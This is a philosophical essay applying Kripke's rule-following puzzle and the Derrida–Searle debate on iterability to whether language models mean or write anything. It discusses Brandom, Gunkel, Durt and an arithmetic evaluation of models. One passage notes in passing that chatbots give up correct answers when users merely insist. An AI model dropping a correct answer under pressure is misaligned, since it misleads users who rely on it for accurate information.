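A machine malfunctions only in relation to what it is supposed to do. A gear that sticks at 57 is a fault in an adding machine but a necessary part of a "quadding" machine. So the reply that the calculator would always give the product if it never malfunctioned already assumes which function it is supposed to compute. Buechner describes this circle in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011). We have to disregard a machine's breakdowns to say which function it computes, but we have to know the function already to say which events are breakdowns. But Stabler argues in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) that the standard account of what it is for a physical system to compute something can avoid the circle.

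We can settle which function a calculator computes by asking what its designers intended. We can't do this for a brain, or for a machine that fell from the sky, because we know of no designer's intentions for either. Language models fall in between. Their developers wanted correct sums but did not design the internal steps that produce them. That aim makes it easier to answer Kripke about a model than about a person. But the answer depends on what other people want from the model, so it gives the model only derived meaning, which doubters already accept.

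A model's training history might provide a standard that belongs more to the model itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the view that training gives internal states the function of getting things right, which makes a failure to do so an error. The sceptic will point out that training included a finite number of sums, all of which also fit some version of quus, and she can say the same about the sums you did at school.

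Lewis's answer to Putnam, that some candidates for what a word means are better than others, helps here too. Your word "plus" would mean addition because no other function that fits the sums you did at school is as natural. Burgess compares this to a crystal that splits along one of its own planes when a jeweller taps it, though he admits he finds the idea incredible. The answer does seem to deal with quus, which nobody would call a natural function.

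Naturalness helps less with Smith's 28. Adding each column separately without carrying is also a simple and natural function, so we can't use naturalness to determine whether Smith is adding badly or doing something else well.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, treat failures on long numbers as a sign that models have not learned the rule. They gave models a procedure for adding digit by digit and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums, while Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero. If the risk of error were the same for each digit, we would expect about 48% from Qwen and 25% from Llama on the longer sums. Qwen's accuracy therefore fell not much more than a careless person's would, even if that person knew the rule, while Llama's fell much more.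 However, Qwen wrote down the steps correctly for only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums, so it often wasn't following the procedure.

These results are a useful measure of how reliably models add, but they don't bear on Kripke's puzzle in the way Barman and colleagues suggest. Kripke's sceptic doubts just as much that someone who gets every sum right means plus. We can count Llama's wrong answers as errors only if we already assume that it was supposed to be adding.

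### Answering to other people

On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact about you alone and asks instead when we are entitled to say that someone means plus. We may say it of Jones if his answers agree with ours often enough, especially in easy cases, and if his mistakes look like ordinary slips rather than answers like 5 for 68 + 57. Saying it is useful because anyone who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does. On this account, Smith's 28 is a mistake because the people who taught her to add would correct it.

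This explains how we use the idea of a mistake, but it doesn't refute the sceptic, because a whole community has also done only finitely many sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the answer relies on a rule about when to say "Jones means plus". If no fact settles which rule anyone follows, no fact settles what that rule is either. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) also looks to the norms of language for a solution, but it treats those norms as a result of what words mean. If they are, they can't also be what gives words their meaning.

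Robert Brandom, whose work inspired Gubelmann's argument about norms, has a richer account of what we hold one another to. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he describes an assertion as a commitment. If you tell a friend that the bill comes to 95, you license her to rely on it, and you take on a duty to defend it if she objects. You also commit yourself to what follows from it, such as that 59 is still owed after she pays 36. Other people keep track of these commitments and hold you to them. On this account, you mean plus, roughly, if you have a place in this practice.

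### Can a model be held to a commitment?

A chatbot does much of what Brandom describes. If you challenge its total, it can show its working, find the slip, withdraw the answer and change whatever depended on it. Developers also train models on sums with known answers, correcting them to our standard for "plus" as we correct children. A defender can also argue that we don't require a child to have a theory of commitment before we say she can add.

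Barman and colleagues argue that an ongoing practice holds a human speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test faces only a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. They are right about benchmarks, but the difference is smaller in conversation, where users often correct models. A correction usually lasts only as long as the conversation, unless the model has memory or its developers later train on the exchange. But a person with severe amnesia also soon forgets corrections, and we can still hold her to what she said a minute ago.

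Chatbots have also tended to give up correct answers when a user simply insists that the answers are wrong. Someone who abandons the answer 125 as soon as anyone objects is following the last speaker rather than the standard for addition. People give in to pressure too, so this counts against a model only to the extent that it gives in more readily than they do.

The most serious doubt is that a chatbot may not bear the consequences of what it says. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, so the commitment was the airline's. An employee's promise can also bind an airline, but the employee has a reputation to lose and may feel ashamed. It is unclear whether a chatbot has anything to lose, and if commitment requires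 that, a chatbot may state commitments without having any.

On Brandom's account, what matters is whether others can sensibly treat the speaker as responsible for giving reasons. They can do this with a chatbot for the length of a conversation. That seems enough to say that its use of "plus" is subject to our standard, but not that it has made a promise.

### Parity or general doubt

Kripke's puzzle supports one form of the symmetry reply. A critic who says that a model can't mean plus because nothing inside it rules out quus has to explain what inside a person rules it out. Several possible explanations, including dispositions, a history of correction and the naturalness of addition, would also apply to machines. A critic who relies on a feeling or a basic fact can still exclude machines, but first has to answer Kripke's objections to those explanations.

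The puzzle gives no reason to think that a model means plus. It raises the same doubt about every speaker, so it can't show that any two of them are alike. The doubt applies equally to a mathematician and to a parrot that has learned to squawk "125", but nobody concludes from this that the parrot can add.

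## The shopping list: Derrida, Searle and meaning without a present speaker

Kripke's sceptic looked for a fact about the speaker that settles what she means. The French philosopher Jacques Derrida had instead asked what words have to be like for anyone to be able to use them. He answered in *Signature, Event, Context*, a lecture to a conference on communication in Montreal in August 1971. An English translation appeared in 1977. That year Searle, who would publish the Chinese Room argument three years later, attacked the lecture in "Reiterating the Differences", and Derrida wrote a reply about eight times as long.

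*Limited Inc* (Derrida, 1988) reprints both of Derrida's essays, along with a summary of Searle's by the editor, Gerald Graff, because Searle declined to have his included. Both men discuss a shopping list that someone writes for himself. The list is a hard case for Derrida because the writer and the reader are the same person, so nobody seems to be absent.

### How a sign works without its author

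Derrida starts from a common view of writing, which he illustrates with the work of the 18th-century philosopher Condillac. According to Condillac, people first have thoughts, then learn to communicate them by sounds, and finally invent writing to reach people who are absent. On this view, writing carries the same thoughts further without altering them.

Derrida thinks this view underestimates the importance of absence. To apply his argument to a shopping list, suppose you write "flour, milk, eggs" on a slip of paper before you go out.

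1. A mark is a sign only if people can repeat it and recognise it as the same sign. If "milk" could occur only once, nobody could learn it or read it.
2. A sign that people can repeat can also work without its author, its intended reader or its original situation. If you drop the list in the street, a stranger can read it.
3. The same is true of speech. We recognise "milk" in different voices and accents, and we can repeat what someone said after she has left.
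4. So what a sign means can't depend entirely on what its author has in mind when she produces it.
5. So a speaker's present intention never completely fixes what her words mean, whether she speaks or writes.

Derrida calls this capacity iterability. He means that a sign can be repeated and can do something different in each new context. The stranger may take your list for a pancake recipe or a list of someone's food allergies. Even if only two people know a code, their messages still count as writing after both have died, because someone else could in principle decipher them. Derrida compares a piece of writing to "a kind of machine" that keeps working after its author has disappeared.

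He gives similar examples from speech. If someone says "The sky is blue", you understand her even if neither of you can see the sky, and even if she is lying. You can also quote any expression, including a meaningless one. The philosopher Edmund Husserl, for instance, used "the green is either" as an example of bad grammar.

Derrida's main target was J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who studied how people do things by speaking, such as betting, promising or getting married. Austin set aside promises that actors make on stage, calling such uses of language "parasitic" on ordinary ones. Derrida objected that a real wedding also depends on a formula that people can repeat and recognise. Likewise, a bank accepts your signature because it looks like your earlier ones, and that repeatable form also allows a forger to copy it.

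### Logocentrism and différance

Derrida called his way of reading philosophy deconstruction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jacques Derrida (1930—2004)* describes it as an attempt to expose and then subvert the oppositions, such as speech versus writing and presence versus absence, behind our dominant ways of thinking.

Logocentrism is the tradition that ranks speech above writing. On this view, meaning begins as a thought in the speaker's mind, speech expresses the thought directly, and writing merely stands for speech. In *Does Writing have a Future?*, the philosopher of technology David Gunkel finds the idea in Aristotle, who called spoken words symbols of mental experience and written words symbols of spoken words. Gunkel also quotes Plato's Socrates, who complains that written words seem intelligent but always give the same answer when you question them. This complaint doesn't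 apply to chatbots, because they can answer questions about what they write, but many other complaints about them resemble older ones about writing.

Derrida introduced the word *différance* in 1968. The French verb *différer* means both "to differ" and "to defer", and he deliberately misspelled the noun *différence* with an *a*. The two spellings sound the same, so the change is noticeable only in writing. *The Differance Engine* (Gunkel, 2026) explains both meanings. Words have to differ from one another, as "cat" differs from "cut". We also have to defer our judgement of what they mean, because it depends on other words, including ones that haven't come yet. "I saw her duck" could be about a bird. If the next words are "under the table", it is probably about a woman keeping her head down. If the sentence after that is "It was eating a crust", the duck is a bird after all. Derrida thinks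 further words could always change our judgement.

### Searle's objections and Derrida's reply

Searle agreed that signs must be repeatable, but pointed out that this holds for every rule-governed system of representation, so it can't distinguish writing from speech. The reader's absence can't either, because people also write for readers who are present. His examples were a shopping list for himself and notes he passes to a companion during a concert. In his view, the important difference is that writing lasts. We can read dead authors because their texts have survived, and he accused Derrida of confusing this permanence with repeatability.

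Searle also denied that an author's absence separates her words from her intentions. To understand a letter from a dead friend, you work out what she meant, just as you would if she were talking to you. Even if you ignore where a sentence came from and treat it simply as a sentence of English, Searle wrote, a meaningful sentence is "a standing possibility of the corresponding (intentional) speech act". "We need milk" is meaningful because someone could use it to tell you that the milk has run out. He concluded that repeatability is compatible with intention, and that it lets speakers express new intentions by combining familiar words according to rules their hearers also know.

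Derrida's reply is often more mocking than clear. Searle had thanked two people for discussing the subject with him, so Derrida treats him as a group of authors and calls him "Sarl", the French abbreviation for a limited company. But he does answer the objections. He had said only that authors and readers can be absent, not that they must be, and that a sign has to be able to work without them.

Derrida thought the shopping list proved his point. You write a list because you expect to forget what you need. The person who reads it in the shop has your name, but she wouldn't need the list if she still remembered everything you had in mind when you wrote it. Likewise, a companion at a concert can read a note you pass them only because it works without further help from you.

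Derrida also denied confusing repeatability with permanence. His argument didn't rely on permanence, and he had applied it to speech, which doesn't last. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Derrida/Searle* similarly holds that Searle didn't realise Derrida's claims about writing also apply to speech. Searle can't have missed this entirely, since Graff's summary lists Derrida's assimilation of speech to writing first among Searle's targets. But his accusation that Derrida simply confused the two concepts seems to fail.

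Derrida and Searle are closer on intention than their tone suggests. Derrida had written in 1971 that "the category of intention will not disappear; it will have its place", but he denied that intention could govern everything about an utterance from that place. In his reply to Searle, he says he more or less agrees with Searle's remark about standing possibilities, but adds that no sentence is ever fully meaningful and no intention is ever fully present.

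Part of this is easy to accept. Your intention alone can't determine what you say, because you need words that other people also use, and those words may cover more or less than you had thought about. If you wrote "milk" without considering whether you wanted one bottle or two, you can't settle it in the shop by trying harder to remember, because you never decided. Even the most careful person writing a shopping list leaves something like this open.

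Derrida goes further, arguing that if a sign can always work without a complete intention behind it, this possibility is part of how signs are built and so affects every use of every sign. The last step is doubtful. Any bridge can collapse, and engineers have to allow for that in every bridge, but it doesn't follow that a bridge carrying traffic has partly collapsed. Likewise, your shopping list left the number of bottles open, but it was clear that you wanted milk and not bread.

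### Writing without a speaker

Gunkel began applying these ideas to chatbots soon after chatbots became popular. His *Deconstruction to the Rescue* takes up Bender's complaint that language models have no access to the real world. He thinks the complaint relies on logocentrism, because it assumes that words get their meaning from a speaker who knows the things they stand for. Language models produce writing without any such speaker, so a critic who holds this assumption has to regard their texts as defective.

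Gunkel thinks the critics should give up the assumption. He relies on Roland Barthes, who argued in his 1967 essay "The Death of the Author" that the many strands of a text come together in its reader. On Gunkel's account, a text gets its meaning when someone reads it, and we then assume the author must have meant it. This happens with novels as well as chatbots' answers. In *Communicative AI* (2025), Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh call the texts of language models "quite literally unauthorized". They don't intend this as a criticism, since Gunkel thinks the authority of human authors has always been a social invention.

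Gunkel's *The Differance Engine* compares différance with the workings of the models in more detail. A model's vector for "dog" matters because of how near it is to those for "puppy" and "cat", which corresponds to differing. The model produces its answer one token at a time. After "To be or not to be, that is the", it might produce "question" or "problem" next, and the earlier words get part of their sense from what follows. This corresponds to deferring.

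The first comparison fits well. The second is looser, because Derrida wasn't describing the order in which people produce words. "I saw her duck under the table" is just as ambiguous once the whole sentence is on the page. Gunkel also says that a model doesn't start with a finished meaning and then express it. That is true up to a point, but Anthropic's evidence that Claude plans some of its text ahead suggests that it doesn't work out everything word by word.

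Leif Weatherby doubts that we need Derrida for this. In *Language Machines* (2025), which Gunkel discusses, he argues that language models match the theory of language that European structuralists developed about a century ago. Ferdinand de Saussure, the Swiss linguist whose lectures inspired structuralism, had already taught that a sign gets its value from its differences from other signs. Weatherby seems right about the vectors, since that comparison doesn't depend on anything Derrida added to Saussure. Iterability is different because it concerns whether words can work when nobody meant anything by them, which is what people disagree about in the case of chatbots.

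Vromen (2024), in *Language Models as Semiotic Machines*, draws on Saussure and Derrida. Saussure divided a sign into a signifier, such as the sound or spelling of "tree", and a signified, the concept that goes with it. Vromen identifies the signifier with a token and the signified with the token's vector. Vromen then uses Derrida to argue that a language model represents writing itself, as a system of signs, rather than a human mind, and concludes that the same theory of meaning can apply to people and machines.

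This is a helpful correction to the idea that a language model must be either a good or a bad imitation of a person. But it can't show that people and machines mean things in the same way, because Vromen chose the theory to fit machines. Vromen looks from the start for one that mentions neither reference nor minds, because a model works only with text and it would be difficult to prove that it has a mind. Vromen also leaves aside training on human feedback, which Coelho Mollo and Millière think is the most likely way for models to acquire a connection to the world.

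### Does the complaint describe all language?

Gunkel says the complaint about models "might not be the indictment critics think it is", because it accurately describes how languages work. His argument is a version of the symmetry reply.

1. Critics complain that language models pass signs around without ever reaching the things the signs stand for.
2. People's words also get their meaning from other words, and nobody reaches things except through signs and interpretation.
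3. So the complaint describes all language. If it showed that a machine's texts have no meaning, it would show that ours have none either.
4. Our texts do have meaning.
5. So the complaint doesn't show that a machine's texts have no meaning.

The conclusion is about texts, and it is plausible. If you ask a chatbot what you need for pancakes, you can take its list to the shop, and the list will work as well as one you wrote yourself. Few people think a fridge understands what milk is, but the list would work even if a fridge had printed it after detecting that the milk was gone.

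That last case also shows that the conclusion implies little about understanding. Gunkel writes that critics are correct to say that ChatGPT doesn't truly understand language, and he objects only when they infer that its output is meaningless. The symbol-grounding objection doesn't require that inference, because it is about intrinsic meaning, not how shoppers interpret a list.

Gunkel could reply that nobody's words have intrinsic meaning, because readers supply the meaning of human texts too, but then we need to know what allows readers to do this. If a reader's thoughts are only more signs that someone else has to interpret, nobody ever supplies any meaning. If her thoughts already mean something to her, then people have something that the critics say machines lack. Models also take in text and respond to it, so Gunkel's view raises the question of whether they read in the same sense as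 we do, which he doesn't answer.

The second premise is also ambiguous. It could mean that people reach things only with the help of signs, or that they never reach anything except signs. Derrida said he didn't mean the second claim by "there is nothing outside the text", though the sentence sounds like it. He explained in *Limited Inc* that we can refer to something real only in an experience that involves interpretation, and that he hadn't denied that words refer to things or confined everything to a book. For example, when you see a white carton, take it for milk and put it in your basket, you get real milk by interpreting what you saw.

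Gunkel quotes this explanation and says that critics have misunderstood the sentence. Yet he also says that for language models there is "quite literally" nothing outside the texts they train on and produce. If he is right about both, the complaint describes models much better than us, because we reach things through interpretation, whereas on his account the models don't reach them at all.

Even the strongest version of Derrida's argument wouldn't make people and machines equal. It would show that no speaker's meaning is ever fully present to her, but it could still be more present to some speakers than to others. No witness remembers a crash perfectly, yet a court treats someone who saw it differently from someone who has only read the other witnesses' statements. Derrida himself wrote that a real wedding repeats a formula differently from an actor's wedding on stage, and he suggested classifying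 the kinds of repetition instead of dividing language into the genuine and the parasitic. A chatbot's "I promise" might be another kind of repetition.

Gunkel considers the objection that he has only swapped technical terms for literary ones. He answers that anyone who calls this a word game assumes there is a purer language for describing what is really happening. This answer is too easy, because it would defend any comparison. A critic can accept that no language is pure and still ask what we learn about a vector by comparing it with différance.

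He describes two positions, that we are all stochastic parrots now and that we aren't because we know what words mean. He doesn't conclude that people are parrots, but thinks Derrida's work could lead to a third position. He leaves the details, and what models reveal about human thought, for later work.

### Three bags of paper

In Inframethodology's *ChatGPT Can't Write*, Thomas Basbøll replies to a paper in which Coeckelbergh and Gunkel say that language models write without speaking. He argues that the models don't write at all, even by Derrida's standards.

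Basbøll imagines three bags of paper slips. The first contains names, the second contains phrases such as "wants to be a", and the third contains professions. If you draw a slip from each bag in turn, you always get a sentence that makes sense, such as "Zahra wants to be a carpenter". Nobody would say that the bags can write. Basbøll thinks that a language model is a more complicated device of the same sort. He also uses Derrida's explanation of "nothing outside the text" against Gunkel, asking where ChatGPT's experience of interpreting anything is if we refer to real things only in an experience of interpreting them.

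Gunkel replied in the comments that whether language models write depends on what we mean by "write". He says they do if writing means arranging words in a row, but he agrees with Basbøll that they don't if it means expressing what a living speaker has in mind. Derrida also used "writing" in a much wider sense, for the system of differences that makes both speech and writing possible, and Gunkel holds that language models depend on this system too. Basbøll asked whether photocopiers do. Gunkel said yes, since otherwise we couldn't tell a copy from the original. Basbøll then asked what challenge language models pose that photocopiers hadn't already posed in 1949, and Gunkel didn't answer him there.

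If a photocopier has the feature that Gunkel finds in language models, that feature is no evidence either way about whether a system understands. He could reply that photocopiers didn't change our ideas about authors because we always knew who had written the original. A chatbot's answer has no original, and readers still find it meaningful. This difference is real, but it concerns our habits as readers rather than what happens inside the machine.

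The bags are a poor model of ChatGPT, though. If Zahra is already a carpenter and you use the bags to decide what she might do next, you will just draw another random profession. Basbøll says in the comments that a model doesn't know grammar or anything else, and merely calculates which word is likely to come next. Another commenter objects that this describes only the final step and ignores what happens in the layers before it. The internal board in Othello-GPT is evidence for the commenter's view. Basbøll eventually falls back on the claim that the right way to describe writing is to describe what it is like to write. That would exclude language models if they have no experiences, but his argument then relies on consciousness instead of Derrida.

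He makes a better point in a footnote about Barthes, which is that an author must have lived and written before she can die and let readers take over. Iterability has a similar limit. A sentence can go on working without its author, but it doesn't follow that language could have worked if nobody had ever meant anything by it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle observed that there can be false coins only where there are genuine ones. Similarly, a chatbot's shopping list works because generations of people have used "milk" to ask for milk. Gunkel can accept this, since language models learn from what people have written. But then the absence of a speaker behind one text is no evidence that language doesn't need speakers.

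### Context and co-text

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt (2025) attributes much of the confusion to using "context" for two different things. Co-text is the text around a word. Context includes co-text as well as the situation, people's behaviour, their purposes and the world they live in. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, and the words around it may not show which. You may need to know who said it and how she felt about the paper's author.

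A language model calculates with relations among tokens, which are co-text. Durt concludes that it doesn't understand language, because understanding requires the rest of the context. The computer scientist Christopher Manning gives the example of a shehnai. If you have never seen or heard one, but someone tells you it is like a traditional Indian oboe, the word has some meaning for you. Manning infers that models, which also learn how words are connected, learn meanings too. Durt replies that the description helps you only because you already know something about India, instruments and music. Harnad's answer about the dictionary is similar, but Durt puts less weight on the senses. He thinks other people's behaviour, and the situations a baby shares with them, are meaningful before the baby knows any words.

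Durt doesn't think that models are parrots either. He argues that calculations with co-text can largely make up for missing context. People wrote the training texts in real situations, so patterns in the text reflect patterns in how people live and act. We can also describe a situation in words. If you tell a chatbot that the shop has run out of milk and that you are making pancakes, it can suggest oat milk. You would have thought of oat milk when you saw the empty shelf, but the chatbot needs you to describe the shelf.

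His distinction also exposes a problem with how Gunkel uses Derrida. Durt points out that Derrida later restated his famous sentence as "there is nothing outside context". For people, this context includes kitchens and shops. For language models, Durt says, there is nothing outside co-text. The two claims sound alike if we use "text" for both, and this similarity is part of the appeal of Gunkel's argument that models work the way all language does.

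Gunkel could reply that people don't have the whole context either, since Derrida argued in 1971 that nobody can ever specify a context completely. This is true, but having part of the context is still different from having only co-text. Gunkel could also point out that he and Durt agree about the main facts, since both say that models don't understand but produce texts that are meaningful to us.

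His strongest reply would be to ask why a model can't receive some context directly. You could point your phone's camera at the empty shelf instead of describing it. Durt says this makes no fundamental difference, because sensors would only give the model more data to relate to other data. But your eyes also send your brain only nerve signals, which it relates to other nerve signals. If you can still see the shelf, then this kind of description can't by itself show that the model has only more co-text. Durt would have to rely on his other claim, that things matter to people before they have words for them, as milk matters to a hungry baby.
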